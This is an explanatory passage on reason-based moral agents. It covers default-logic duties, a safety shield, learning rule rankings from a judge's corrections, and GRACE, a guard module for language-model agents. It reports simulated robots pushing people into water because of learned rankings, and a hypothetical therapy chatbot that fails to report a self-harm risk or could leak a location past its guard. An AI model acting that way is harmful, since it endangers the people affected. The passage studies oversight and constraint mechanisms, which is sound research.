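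A defeated rule can still defeat another rule. Suppose an adult is drowning to the west and a child to the east, too far apart for a robot to save both. Saving the child ranks first, saving the adult second and not pushing anyone third. To reach the adult, the robot must cross the west bridge and push someone off. It can reach the child by pushing someone else off the east bridge or by going north around the water. The rule to save the child defeats the rule to save the adult, but the adult rule is still triggered and still defeats the rule against pushing. The robot's only obligation is therefore to save the child, and it may push the person off the east bridge even though the northern route would harm nobody.

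A designer could fix both faults by changing the definition of defeat, for instance by letting several higher rules together defeat a lower one, and by requiring that a defeating rule not be defeated itself. The heavy computation is harder to avoid. At each step, the 2024 agent tests every scenario, and the number of scenarios doubles with each new rule, from 1,024 with ten rules to more than a million with twenty.

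Horty also extends the logic in two ways that the bridge robot does not use. Rules can determine the priorities among other rules, and a rule can exclude another from consideration without requiring anything incompatible with it. Exclusion plays the same role as the undercutters in Alcaraz and colleagues' formalism, so it could also handle the case of the stolen library book.

### From an obligation to a step

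Baum and colleagues treat an obligation such as "rescue the person" as an action type rather than one of the moves the robot can make. They identify an action type with the set of all sequences of steps that carry it out. Since the robot chooses one step at a time, only the first step of each sequence matters for its next move. First(r) is the set of first steps of sequences that carry out the rescue, and First(n) is the set of first steps of sequences that comply with the no-push duty.

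Suppose the robot is at the northern end of the bridge and the person blocking it is on the next square to the south. Then

First(r) = {south}

First(n) = {north, east, west, stand still, pull someone out}

The two sets have no step in common, so the robot infers that it cannot fulfil both duties and adds ¬(n ∧ r) to W before it tests any scenario. Nair and Horty defend this order, arguing that an agent should find out whether rescuing Max rules out lunch with Emma before deciding which to give up.

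After the logic has selected a proper scenario, the shield allows only the steps that conform to every duty in it:

Shield = the intersection of First(Conc(δ)) for all rules δ in the chosen scenario

If the scenario contains only the rescue rule, the robot must go south. If it contains only the no-push rule, the robot may take any of the five actions other than going south, and it chooses the one that is best for its delivery.

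How long the robot may delay a rescue depends on which sequences of actions count as one. Suppose the rescue takes five steps and the person can stay afloat for twenty. If every sequence that ends in a rescue within twenty steps counts, the robot can spend several steps on its delivery first without violating its duty. Dargasz imagines a river that people cannot climb out of but do not drown in. There the robot could put off the rescue forever without taking a forbidden step.

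She explains this with a distinction from computer science. "Nobody is pushed" is a safety property, so if the robot violates it, it does so at a definite moment. "Everyone in the water is eventually rescued" is a liveness property, which the robot could still satisfy however long it has delayed. A filter on single steps can enforce a safety property but not a liveness property, because no single step violates the latter.

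### Constraints and tasks

Dargasz therefore treats the duty not to push as a moral constraint, which limits how the robot may pursue its delivery but usually leaves it several moves to choose from. She treats the duty to rescue as a moral task (or "moral goal"), for which the robot has to put the delivery aside.

She argues that the robot should make its best effort at a task, since it is better to pull someone out sooner than later. A neural network therefore learns a policy for the task, and the duty permits only the move that this policy selects. In a footnote, she adds that consequentialist accounts support treating tasks as something to optimise. Many deontologists would also want the robot to hurry, but the footnote shows that a designer can make ethical assumptions when translating duties into behaviour, even after settling the reasons.

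If the chosen scenario includes a task, the network for that task controls the robot. If it includes only constraints, the shield removes the unsafe moves and the delivery policy chooses among the remaining moves. Dargasz proves that the move for a task never breaks another duty in the same scenario. If another duty ruled out that move, the two duties would share no first step, so the robot would classify them as incompatible and they could not both belong to a proper scenario.

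The proof is correct, but it relies on counting duties as incompatible very readily. Suppose a robot can reach a drowning person by either of two bridges. Someone is standing on the shorter one, and the longer one takes ten more steps but still gets the robot there in time. In the 2024 design, taking the longer bridge is one way to carry out the rescue, so the duties are compatible and the robot must take a step that suits both. In Dargasz's design, only the rescue network's preferred move counts as carrying out the rescue. If the network prefers the shorter bridge, the robot walks up to the person standing there, and its two duties then conflict. The rescue ranks higher, so the robot pushes that person into the water.

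Whether the network prefers the shorter bridge depends on its training. It earns its reward when nobody is left in the water, so pushing someone in delays the reward, because the robot must then rescue a second person. But if the second rescue takes fewer than ten steps, pushing is still quicker. Dargasz says that the rewards need not encode trade-offs between duties because the ranking resolves them. Here, though, whether the robot pushes somebody depends on a comparison of travel times.

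If the networks for two tasks select different next moves, the robot treats the tasks as incompatible, even when it has time to do one after the other.

### Three networks

In Dargasz's implementation, the reason theory is a graph whose nodes stand for either facts or duties. The links between them are the default rules, and they also store the ranking. Three separately trained neural networks turn the results into moves.

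| Network | What it does | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | selects moves towards the destination | 1 on arrival |
| Rescue | selects moves towards people in the water | a positive reward once nobody is left in the water |
| Bridge-guarding | predicts which move would push someone | a reward for finding that move |

The delivery and rescue networks use deep Q-learning. Each learns to estimate the discounted sum of future rewards for every available move and recommends the move with the highest estimate. Read literally, the formula for the rescue reward also grants it when the last person in the water drowns, because the simulation removes drowned people from the map. Dargasz describes the reward as being for rescues, and her code may exclude this case. Either way, discounting would still favour a prompt rescue.

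Dargasz instead trained the bridge-guarding network as an adversary, in single-step episodes, to find the move most likely to push someone off the bridge. To avoid that move, the robot ranks its possible moves by their value for the delivery, and the shield allows the highest-ranked safe one. The result is the same as if the shield had removed the unsafe move beforehand and the robot had chosen from the rest.

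Dargasz calls this part highly prototypical and points out two assumptions behind it. The first is that at most one move in any state is dangerous, which is false if the robot is on a narrow bridge between two people. The second is that the network needs to check only one step ahead, so the robot may walk right up to someone as long as it does not bump into them. A designer who wanted the robot to keep its distance would need a different method.

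### What people still have to supply

The designer wrote a function that labels morally relevant facts in the simulation by reading everyone's true position on the map. Dargasz also allows designers to add general knowledge to W, such as "if someone is drowning, someone is in need". A rule about helping people in need would then apply to drowning without a separate rule, but only because a person had written down the connection.

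The robot also needs a way to link duties to moves. Baum and colleagues assume that it already has the set of suitable first steps for every duty in every state, and leave the challenge of learning these sets to future work. Dargasz's networks do much of this learning, but someone still has to decide whether each duty is a constraint or a task and devise a way to train for it. A robot could therefore learn the rule "if someone has fainted, fetch help" through correction and still be unable to act on it, because no network has been trained to fetch help.

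Dargasz wrote a separate program, which she calls the translator, that specifies for her simulated moral judge which moves count as fulfilling each duty. The translator requires the robot to take the shortest path to a drowning person and, if several people are in the water, to go first to the one who fell in earliest. That order is a moral choice, since a utilitarian would presumably want whichever order saves the most people, and someone who agreed with Taurek might prefer to toss a coin. A reviewer who inspected only the default rules and their ranking would miss this choice, because it is in the translator's code.

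## How the agent learns reasons from corrections

Designers have to supply a good deal in advance, but the default rules and their ranking can come from the moral judge. After each step, the judge considers the state the robot was in, the morally relevant facts and the action it took. If the action was acceptable, the judge does nothing. Otherwise the judge reports a duty that the robot should have fulfilled, together with the fact that was the reason for it:

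MoralJudge(state, facts, action) = (duty, reason)

If the robot continued its delivery while someone was drowning, the report would be (rescue, "a person is drowning"). Baum and colleagues expect people to find this easy, because people naturally say what someone did wrong and why. A report is also more informative than a penalty. The robot could learn from a penalty of 1 that its action was bad, but not which fact mattered or what it should have done instead.

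### Two corrections at the bridge

When the robot receives a report with duty φ and reason X, it makes two changes. It adds the rule X → φ to D, its set of default rules, unless the rule is already there. It then ranks that rule above every rule in S*, the proper scenario it was acting on:

D becomes D ∪ {X → φ}

< becomes < ∪ {δ < (X → φ) for every δ in S*}

The second change should stop the robot from repeating the mistake, because it was following the rules in S* when it neglected the duty.

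Suppose the robot has no rules yet, and a person on the bridge is standing in its way. The only scenario is the empty one, so the shield removes nothing. Following its delivery policy, the robot goes south and bumps into the person, who happens to keep their footing. The judge reports the duty not to push and gives the person's presence on the bridge as the reason. The robot adds the no-push rule, but the ranking stays empty because S* contained no rules.

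Later, one person is drowning and another is blocking the robot's way to them. The robot's only rule is the no-push rule, so it stays off the bridge. A judge who puts rescue first tells the robot that it had a duty to rescue the person because they were drowning. The robot adds the rescue rule and ranks it above the no-push rule, which was in S*. After two mistakes, it has both rules and the priority order that Baum and colleagues chose as their example.

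The robot might have learned less if events had come in a different order. If it had learned the rescue rule while the bridge was empty, it would have both rules but no ranking, and would choose at random when they first conflicted. If it happened to choose the rescue, the judge would report nothing and the robot would still have no ranking. It adds the ranking only after a wrong choice, so each random choice halves the chance that it still has none.

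A lack of corrections is therefore weak evidence that a robot has learned the right reasons. A robot with no rules whose deliveries never take it across a bridge will not push anyone, so the judge will never correct it for pushing. A robot that starts with no rules must also neglect each duty before it can learn that duty. This harms no one in a simulation, but somebody could drown in a real river. If designers gave the robot a few widely accepted rules at the start, as Dargasz suggests, it could avoid the most predictable of these mistakes.

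The procedure only adds rules. Suppose the robot has the rule "if a person is in the water, rescue them" and drags a swimmer ashore. The judge has to name a duty that the robot violated, such as leaving people alone when they are swimming safely, and cannot just report that the robot had no duty to rescue the swimmer. The robot then adds a rule for the named duty and ranks it above the old one. This works only if the robot can already register that a person is swimming safely.

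### Rankings that the judge never stated

Dargasz adds a step to the procedure. If earlier corrections ranked rescuing people above not pushing them, and not pushing people above not running over dogs, her version also ranks rescuing people above not running over dogs. (Mathematically, this takes the transitive closure of the order.) Without this step, the robot would choose at random the first time it could reach a drowning person only by running over a dog.

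The robot can also learn a ranking that the judge would reject. Suppose it knows only the no-push rule. Someone is standing on the bridge, and someone else is drowning near the northern shore, where the robot can reach them without crossing. The robot ignores the drowning person, and the judge reports the duty to rescue. The robot could have fulfilled both duties, so the judge has not said which comes first. But because the no-push rule was in S*, the robot ranks the rescue rule above it, and would now push someone off the bridge if a rescue required it.

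This happens because the robot ranks the new rule above everything in S*, whether or not the duties conflict. A designer could restrict the change to rules that conflict with the new one in the case at hand. The robot could find those rules using its existing check for which duties share a first step.

### When corrections contradict each other

On Monday, an adult on a bridge is blocking the robot's way to a drowning person. The robot stays off the bridge, and the judge says it should have rescued the drowning person. On Tuesday, a small child is blocking the way. The robot crosses, the child falls in, and the judge says the robot should not have pushed someone on the bridge.

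The robot registers the same two facts on both days, "a person is on the bridge" and "a person is drowning". Monday's correction leads it to rank the rescue rule above the no-push rule, and Tuesday's leads it to the opposite ranking. Horty's logic doesn't allow such a cycle in the priority order, but the published algorithm adds the second ranking without checking for the first.

When the two duties next conflict, each rule defeats the other. Neither is binding in any scenario, so the only proper scenario is the empty one and the shield allows every action. The robot goes south toward its destination and pushes the person off the bridge to deliver its package. The rescue rule becomes binding again only when the bridge is clear.

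Further corrections do not help. If the judge reports either duty again, the robot already has the rule, and the empty scenario contains nothing to rank it against. A program could avoid this by deleting the old ranking whenever it adds the opposite one, but the robot would then treat the next person on the bridge according to whichever correction came last.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that people may give inconsistent feedback and leave the problem to future research. For the first implementation, they planned an automatic judge that derives its reports from a fixed reason theory. Dargasz built several such judges, which teach different priorities.

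Even a consistent judge can produce a contradictory ranking. Suppose an automatic judge always puts not pushing first. In the case near the northern shore, it reports the neglected rescue, and the robot ranks the rescue rule above the no-push rule. When the two duties later conflict, the robot crosses the bridge, and the judge reports the push. The robot then adds the opposite ranking, which creates the same circle as before, although the judge's priorities never changed. In her experiments, Dargasz used a judge that puts rescue first, so the extra ranking of rescue above not pushing happens to be correct.

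### Learning from precedent

Baum and colleagues credit Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty's *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022) as the inspiration for their update procedure. Canavotto and Horty model their approach on common-law courts, which build up the law case by case instead of writing a complete code in advance.

Suppose a court rules that a man was entitled to break his neighbour's fence to put out a fire. The decision implies that, in this case, the danger of the fire took priority over the neighbour's property. A later court hearing a similar case has to rule the same way unless it can point to a relevant difference, such as firefighters already being at the scene. Lawyers call pointing to such a difference "distinguishing" the earlier case. A court with enough authority can also overrule the earlier decision, but it has to treat that decision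 as a mistake.

This relies on a test of consistency. A set of decisions is consistent if at least one non-circular ranking of the reasons agrees with every decision in the set. A new decision is acceptable only if adding it keeps the set consistent. The court can apply this test without a complete ranking, so it can leave open how the law would treat conflicts that nobody has brought to court.

The reason-based agent adopts only part of the practice. Like a later court, it draws a ranking from each decision, but it does not check whether the ranking is consistent with earlier ones. A designer could add that check. The robot would then find on Tuesday that the new ranking contradicts Monday's, and ask the judge whether Monday's correction was a mistake or the two cases differ.

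The judge might answer that a small child is much less likely to survive a fall. To distinguish the cases, the designer would add the fact "a child is on the bridge" and the rule "if a child is on the bridge, do not push them off", ranked above the rescue rule. The robot would then rescue the drowning person if an adult was in the way and stay off the bridge if a child was. Both corrections would fit into one ranking without a circle.

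The judge cannot make this repair alone, because someone has to extend the program that labels the facts. If the corrections conflict only because the judge's opinion changed, there is no difference between the cases to add. The check would still show the conflict, but the judge would have to decide which correction to keep.

### Corrections that change nothing

Dargasz says that after a correction, the robot's reasoning will agree with the judge whenever the same facts hold. This fails if the ranking contains a circle. It also fails when the robot can fulfil any two of three duties but not all three, as with the drowning person, the person on the bridge and the dog. If the robot has drawn the scenario that leaves out the rescue, the judge reports the duty to rescue. But the rescue rule already ranks above the other two, so the correction changes nothing and the robot may draw the same scenario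 again.

Other corrections have no effect because the robot and the judge understand a duty differently. Dargasz's simulated judge objects when the robot steps onto an occupied bridge without hitting anyone, or when it rescues the nearest person before the one who fell in first, as its networks have learned to do. The judge therefore corrects the robot even when their rules and ranking match, and the robot disregards these corrections because it already has the rule and the ranking.

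In these cases, the judge objects to how the robot carries out its duties, which is determined by the rewards in training. Corrections don't change those rewards, so the judge could repeat the same complaint indefinitely. To act on the complaint, a system would first have to work out which of its parts was at fault.

### GRACE: a moral reasoner outside the agent

Jahn and colleagues include such a step in GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment), which they designed for almost any kind of agent, including language models. They say that most agents use a single policy to decide both what would achieve the task and what is morally acceptable, and they call this the flattening problem. If a single neural network makes both decisions, reviewers cannot inspect or test its moral part separately, and people affected by a decision have no particular rule to object to.

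GRACE divides the work among three modules:

permitted types = Moral Module(observation)

proposed action = Decision-Making Module(permitted types, observation)

final action = Guard(proposed action, permitted types, observation)

The Moral Module applies default rules to what it observes and derives which types of action are permitted, such as "protect this information". The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent, such as a language model, and proposes the action that best serves the agent's task within those limits. The Guard checks whether the proposed action belongs to a permitted type. If it doesn't, the Guard blocks it and may request another.

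As in the bridge example, duties concern types of action rather than single steps. Whether a particular message or phone call counts as respecting privacy depends on the situation, and in some settings the Guard can only estimate whether it does.

A Moral Advisor, GRACE's name for the moral judge, reports the action the agent took, the type of action the Advisor expected instead, and the reason. The Moral Module then looks for the source of the mistake. If the Moral Module had permitted the wrong types of action, it changes its rules. If the Decision-Making Module proposed something outside the permitted types and the Guard let it through, the Moral Module passes the correction on to both.

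### The therapy assistant

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with TherapAI, a hypothetical version of the mental health chatbot described at the start of this reference. It begins with two rules and learns a third.

| Rule | Content | Ranks above |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy rule | If information is private, protect it | no other rule |
| Wish rule | If the patient expresses a wish, follow it | the privacy rule |
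| Reporting rule (learned) | If harm is foreseeable, report it | the privacy rule |

The first two rules conflict if, say, a patient asks the chatbot to send her diagnosis to her sister. The diagnosis is private, but the rule to follow her wishes ranks higher, so the chatbot should send it. If she instead asks not to discuss her family, the chatbot can follow both rules.

When a patient says they plan to hurt themselves in the park, the message contains a private location but no wish, so only the privacy rule applies. "Protect the location" is then the only permitted type of action, which rules out telling the emergency services where the patient is. In Jahn and colleagues' account, the Decision-Making Module then does nothing, and the Guard approves because this doesn't disclose the location.

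The privacy rule only partly explains this. It would have allowed the chatbot to urge the patient to call a crisis line, and a capable language model might well have done so. But no rule required the chatbot to do anything about the danger, so the Guard had no basis for flagging its failure to act.

An advisor who sees this says the chatbot should have reported the risk because harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module finds that its own rules were at fault because reporting was not among the types of action they permitted. It adds a rule to report risks when harm is foreseeable and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only rule that had applied.

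In the next case, the patient announces the same plan and asks the chatbot not to intervene. All three rules now apply. The reporting rule defeats the privacy rule, but it also conflicts with the wish rule, and no correction has ranked those two. The Moral Module therefore permits either reporting the danger or following the wish. The 2024 robot would choose at random, but GRACE leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module, which may consider how likely an intervention is to succeed.

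Suppose the agent decides to report the danger and proposes calling a certain number. The Guard checks whether the call would count as reporting the danger, and may reject it if the number does not belong to an emergency service. The Guard would also have approved a decision to follow the patient's wish, since both types of action were permitted.

### Problems in the therapy example

If the chatbot follows the wish not to intervene, it no longer has a duty to keep the patient's location private, because the reporting rule still defeats the privacy rule even though the chatbot isn't reporting anything. Jahn and colleagues list two permitted types in this case, reporting the danger and following the wish, and neither includes protecting the location. The chatbot could therefore leave the patient alone and disclose the location to an advertiser, and the Guard would not count this as a moral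 violation. A designer could prevent this by letting only the rules in the chosen scenario defeat others.

The Guard's test can also pass an action that violates a duty when several duties apply at once. Jahn and colleagues require an action to fit at least one permitted type, which works when the chatbot must choose between reporting the danger and following a wish. But if a patient has asked not to discuss her family and has also given her home address, the chatbot should both avoid the topic and protect the address. If the Moral Module lists these as two separate types, a message that avoids the topic but reveals the address passes the test. The module would have to combine them into a single type. The 2024 shield in effect does this by requiring each step to fit every duty in the scenario.

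GRACE can also acquire rankings that the advisor never stated. In the worked example, the Moral Module ranks a new rule above every rule that applied in the case. If the first patient had also asked the chatbot not to mention their family, the wish rule would have applied too, and the reporting rule would rank above both it and the privacy rule. When the next patient pleaded with the chatbot not to intervene, the chatbot would have to report the danger. Many people would welcome that result, but it would depend on an earlier patient's unrelated remark about their family.

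The bridge simulation labels the facts, but a language-model agent has to infer them from messages. The reporting rule applies only if the Moral Module recognises that harm is foreseeable. A patient might write that they are giving away their belongings and won't need another appointment. If the module does not infer a risk from this, the chatbot will not report one. Repeating the advisor's earlier correction will not help, because the chatbot already has the reporting rule. Someone has to improve the part of the module that interprets messages.

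### Implementations

Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept programs that Dargasz released in January 2026, one for reinforcement learning and one, called Guardiance, for language models. They say the programs show the approach is feasible, but give no measurements from them. TherapAI is only a thought experiment.

They are also developing a full version of GRACE as open-source software. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces the agent's task performance and adds to the computing required, and how reliably the agent keeps to its constraints. They also intend to study whether the system can take advice from real human overseers. Dargasz's automatic judges could not test this, because their reports came from fixed rules and never contradicted each other.

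## What the bridge experiments showed

Dargasz tested the reason-based agent in several simulated bridge worlds and, where she could, compared it with an agent trained on moral rewards. At the blocked bridge, the reward-trained agent harmed nobody, while the reason-based agent pushed someone into the river. She argues that the reason-based approach is still better for a robot that has to work outside the simulation.

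### The two agents

The first world is a seven-by-seven grid with two shores and one bridge. One person walks across the bridge. Another walks along the southern shore, reaches a dangerous spot and falls into the water. A collision on the bridge always pushes the person into the water, and anyone in the water drowns after 15 steps. Neither agent can observe how long a drowning person has left.

Dargasz trained the reason-based agent's delivery and rescue networks for 3,000 episodes each, and its bridge-guarding network for 30,000 single-step episodes. The agent then ran for 100 episodes with an automatic judge that puts rescue first. By the end, it had learned the rescue rule, the no-push rule and the judge's ranking.

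The comparison agent has a single network that learns everything at once. It earns 1 for a delivery and 1 for clearing the water of people, and loses 1 for each push. Dargasz combined these rewards using Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method for finding a large enough ethical weight. If the robot always starts in the same corner, a weight of 0.53 is enough. If it can start anywhere, the weight has to be at least 3.56, because the robot may be one step from its destination when it has to turn back for a rescue. She trained the agent for 30,000 episodes with a weight of 3.45, slightly below that minimum, so the method's guarantee did not strictly apply.

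### The fixed dilemma

Each agent then went through 1,000 test episodes.

| | Reason-based agent | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescue score | 631 | 874 |
| Pushes | 44 | 0 |

Both agents rescued everyone who was in the water. The comparison agent had a higher rescue score because it had learned where the second person always falls in, so it went there and waited. The reason-based agent often delivered its package before the fall, which ended the episode.

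The reason-based agent detected a conflict between its duties in 44 episodes and made 44 pushes. The numbers match by design because the agent detects a conflict when the rescue network's preferred move would push someone, and then makes that move. The match shows that the parts of the system work together, but not that the robot had to push anyone.

The agent could have waited. In the same situation, the comparison agent stood still for one step, let the person on the bridge move on, and still reached the drowning person in time. At the discount factor of 0.9 used in training, a rescue five steps away is worth 0.59 and one six steps away is worth 0.53. Waiting therefore reduces the agent's discounted reward by about 0.06, while a push reduces it by 1.

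Pushing the person off the bridge did not save the reason-based agent any time. Dargasz observed that the agent rescues the nearest person first, which after a push is the person from the bridge. Pulling that person out takes at least one step, and waiting would have taken one step. Nobody drowned in these episodes, but the push benefited no one.

### When drowning is random

Next, Dargasz put the reason-based agent, without retraining, into a world where a collision had a 0.5 probability of pushing someone into the water. A person in the water could now drown at any step. Each of the 1,000 episodes started with one person drowning and another blocking the way.

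| Probability of drowning per step | Pushes | Rescue score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 456 | 761 |
| 0.11 | 458 | 719 |
| 0.3 | 450 | 413 |

The robot kept putting rescue first, as its ranking requires. Under Dargasz's formula, the rescue score rises whenever the robot clears the water, even if the first person drowned and the robot pulled out someone it had pushed in. The scores of 761 and 413, which Dargasz takes as the number of episodes in which the robot arrived in time, may therefore overstate how many of the people drowning at the start survived.

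It is also unclear which map produced these results. According to the main text, only the randomness changed, but the appendix describes a larger map with three bridges and four people.

Dargasz did not run the comparison agent in this world, because the method for finding its ethical weight assumes that each action has only one possible result. These tests therefore show that the reason-based agent keeps the same priorities when drowning is random, but they don't show that it performs better than an agent trained on rewards.

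### Moving the person to the other bridge

Another world has two bridges, and someone always stands on the left one. Dargasz first trained the reason-based agent's delivery network without the shield, and the network learned to cross the left bridge. With the shield on, the robot kept trying to enter that bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. After she retrained the network with the shield on, the robot used the right bridge, delivered every package and pushed nobody. The comparison agent did equally well in this world.

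She then moved the person to the right bridge.

| Agent | Deliveries | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Reason-based, no retraining | 1,000 | 438 |
| Reason-based, new bridge-guarding network | 586 | 0 |
| Reason-based, new bridge-guarding and delivery networks | 1,000 | 0 |
| Comparison, no retraining | 477 | 195 |
| Comparison, new ethical weight and full retraining | 1,000 | 0 |

Before retraining, the reason-based agent made more deliveries than the comparison agent but pushed people more than twice as often. It had the no-push rule, but its bridge-guarding network had been trained only with someone on the left bridge and did not recognise the danger on the right one. The agent detected no conflict in any episode.

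Dargasz stresses that an engineer can repair the reason-based agent by replacing only the networks that no longer work. The comparison agent needs a new ethical weight, here 2.49 instead of 1.95, and has to learn everything again. The advantage was modest in this test because the reason-based agent needed two new networks. After the first replacement, the agent also kept trying to enter the blocked bridge, and an engineer would have to work out why.

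The reason-based agent's advantage over the comparison agent was clearer when the spot where people fall in changed from the shore to a bridge. Both agents kept looking in the old spot. The reason-based agent had a rescue score of 99, with someone in the water in 396 episodes, while the comparison agent had a rescue score of 61, with someone in the water in 791. Replacing the rescue network was enough to fix the reason-based agent.

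### A larger map

The reason-based agent made all 1,000 deliveries on a nine-by-nine map with three bridges and four people. Its rescue score was 568, and someone was in the water in 577 episodes. It pushed people 40 times, again the same as the number of conflicts it detected. Dargasz could not train a comparison agent because calculating the ethical weight took longer than her two-hour limit.

This is a serious problem for that way of calculating the weight, but not for moral rewards in general. A designer could try several large weights and test the resulting agents, although this would give up the mathematical guarantee. The reason-based agent has no guarantee of good behaviour either, since it relies on networks that may misclassify moves as safe or dangerous.

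### Did the comparison agent overfit?

A learning system overfits when it relies on features of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Dargasz argues that this explains the comparison agent's success at the blocked bridge. The agent could not observe the 15-step limit, but it could learn from experience that there was enough time to wait. At a real river, it could not count on that. The reason-based agent got its priority from a judge who was assumed not to know the limit, so the priority could not depend on the limit.

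Her explanation fits the comparison agent's habit of waiting where people fall in. The test with the moved danger spot showed that this habit is useless when people fall in somewhere else. In another world, the agent walked around its destination while someone was still in the water, which would be undesirable in a real delivery robot. It probably did this because delivering the package ended training episodes, and with them any chance of a rescue reward.

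Her explanation is much less convincing for the wait at the bridge. Suppose the rewards are the same, but drowning is random and the person on the bridge will move after one step. With a drowning probability of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, a one-step delay leaves 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the value of a rescue. Since a rescue is worth at most 1, the agent loses at most 0.37 by waiting. If it goes ahead, it has an even chance of pushing the person, for an average loss of 0.5. The agent should therefore wait, even without a 15-step limit to rely on. With a two-step wait, it could lose as much as 0.60, and going ahead could then score higher.

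An agent could learn to wait one step without overfitting. Dargasz did not test her comparison agent under random drowning, so it is unknown whether that agent would have learned to do this. She acknowledges that a designer could also reduce overfitting by training a reward-based agent in worlds with different drowning times, though random drowning would require a different method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues'.

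The dispute also depends on what a robot should do when it does not know how long someone can stay afloat. This uncertainty makes speed more important, but saving a second does not always justify pushing someone. A passer-by would probably shout at the person on the bridge to move, then wait a moment. The judge's ranking rules this out whenever the rescue network favours going straight ahead, because the agent's rules treat someone about to step aside the same as someone who will never move.

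### Moral robustness

Dargasz claims three advantages for the reason-based agent. The first is moral robustness, which means that morally significant changes in behaviour are proportional to morally significant changes in the circumstances. A rise in the probability of drowning from 0.1 to 0.11 should not reverse a robot's priorities. It cannot reverse the reason-based agent's priorities, because the agent's reasoning does not use probabilities.

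An agent trained on rewards will have such tipping points. In the example with a one-step wait, if a rescue without waiting would immediately earn the full reward of 1, the tipping point is a drowning probability of about 0.44. The agent waits if the probability is lower and risks the push if it is higher. The designer chose the rewards and the discount factor but may never have thought about the 0.44 threshold. Dargasz is right that somebody should decide such tipping points deliberately.

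However, her definition also requires behaviour to change when relevant circumstances change. Raising the probability of drowning from 0.1 to 0.3 almost halved the rescue score. Many people would consider that increase when deciding whether to risk a push, but the reason-based agent cannot. Dargasz recognises this as a significant limitation.

The blocked-bridge test is a more direct problem for her claim. Moving a person from the left bridge to the right one makes no moral difference, yet the number of pushes rose from 0 to 438. Her definition of robustness is about behaviour, and the agent's behaviour was not robust, even though its rules and ranking were.

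### Trustworthiness

Dargasz counts an artificial agent as morally trustworthy if it is reliably competent at moral decisions and consistently willing to act on them. People usually also expect a trustworthy person to have good motives, but she drops that requirement because machines have no motives in the human sense. Instead, she treats an agent as willing if its design binds it to its duties. She adds that people can check the agent's competence themselves, because a display shows which facts the agent has registered and which duties it treats as binding.

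Binding an agent to its duties works only if the agent can identify which moves would violate them. On the right bridge, the display would have shown a binding duty not to push while the robot pushed someone in. A person who trusted the robot because of its display would have understood its reasoning but wrongly predicted what it would do. To trust the robot itself, they would also need evidence about its networks.

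### Internal and external justification

The last advantage Dargasz claims is that the agent's actions are morally justifiable. Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the agent's own reasons support it, and externally justified, or morally justifiable, if the reasons that actually exist support it. Their design aims to restrict the agent to internally justified actions.

In the fixed dilemma, the robot's push was internally justified, because the robot had a reason to rescue the drowning person and ranked that reason first. But it is hard to see how the push was externally justified, since waiting one step would have kept one person dry and still saved the other. The pushes on the right bridge were not even internally justified, because the robot's own reasons counted against them.

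Dargasz defends the push in the fixed dilemma on the grounds that the judge did not know how long a person could stay afloat or how likely a collision was to push someone in. She argues that putting rescue first is sound moral reasoning under those conditions. She is appealing to what someone ought to do given what they know, as in Thomson's light-switch example. That standard is reasonable, but it is stricter than asking whether the agent followed its own ranking, because the judge must also be right that putting rescue first is the best response to not knowing.

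After watching 100 episodes, a human judge would probably also notice that collisions always push people into the water and that there is usually time to wait. Dargasz prefers to hide such results from the judge if they reflect only the simulation, so that the agent does not learn priorities that fail elsewhere. If the statistics came from real rivers, she thinks the judge should use them.

The wording of the duty also creates some of the conflict, because even a one-step wait violates a duty to rescue people as quickly as possible. Dargasz points out that a duty to rescue people before they drown might leave time to let someone off the bridge. But that duty alone would not make the robot help a person who was stuck in the water but not in danger of drowning.

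### Can a machine act for the right reasons?

Even if all the robot's actions were externally justified, some philosophers would deny that it acted for the right reasons. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) raises two objections to weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. The first is that no list of rules can replace moral judgement, because people need judgement to apply the rules and recognise exceptions. A machine that relies on rules will therefore make moral mistakes, however good its sensors are.

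The second objection would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes:

1. To act for a reason, an agent needs certain mental states, such as beliefs and desires, or an attitude of taking a fact to be a reason.
2. Machines have no such mental states.
3. So a machine never acts for the right reasons, even when it does what those reasons support.
4. There is a moral reason not to give life-and-death decisions to something that cannot act for the right reasons.

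To support the last step, Purves and colleagues imagine a soldier who obeys the rules of war but is a sociopath, unmoved by any moral consideration. They also imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain race, and who kills only legitimate targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to fight, even if he behaved perfectly. Purves and colleagues regard this as a pro tanto objection, one that other considerations can outweigh, so a machine that made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers might still be the better choice.

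One reply is that the robot at the bridge has no hatred to act on, so it resembles the sociopath rather than the racist. Some of the unease about the sociopath may come from suspecting that he would break the rules if it suited him, and a robot with no interests of its own would have no such motive. This reply will not satisfy anyone who would still feel uneasy even if the sociopath were certain to behave well.

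Defenders of the reason-based agent can also say that it acts for reasons in a weaker sense. It turns back because it registers that someone is drowning, and it would continue its delivery without that fact or the rescue rule. Purves and colleagues could reply that a thermostat also responds to facts, and nobody thinks it takes the cold as a reason. But the robot also ranks its reasons and changes them when corrected. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots need to respond appropriately to human blame, and learning from a judge's corrections is a simple version of that. None of this shows that the robot has the mental states in the first premise.

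Whether the robot needs real moral motives depends on the job. If nobody else is near the river, the person drowns without the robot, so its lack of such motives is a weak objection to using it. The objection is stronger when the robot pushes one person into the river to reach another, because it is then deciding whom to put in danger.

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that machines that are both generally intelligent and good will have to make their own moral judgements. If Purves and colleagues are right about what such judgements require, these machines may need something like beliefs and desires. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, note a related worry that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people rely on in moral decisions.

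The objection about rules is more relevant to the bridge experiments. Learning from cases helps, but between corrections the robot applies the rules it has. Its two rules and their ranking leave out judgements such as letting someone step aside first. The pushes on the right bridge were a different kind of failure, because the robot had the relevant moral rule but was wrong about which move would push someone in. Purves and colleagues would call this an empirical mistake.

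### How to evaluate such an agent

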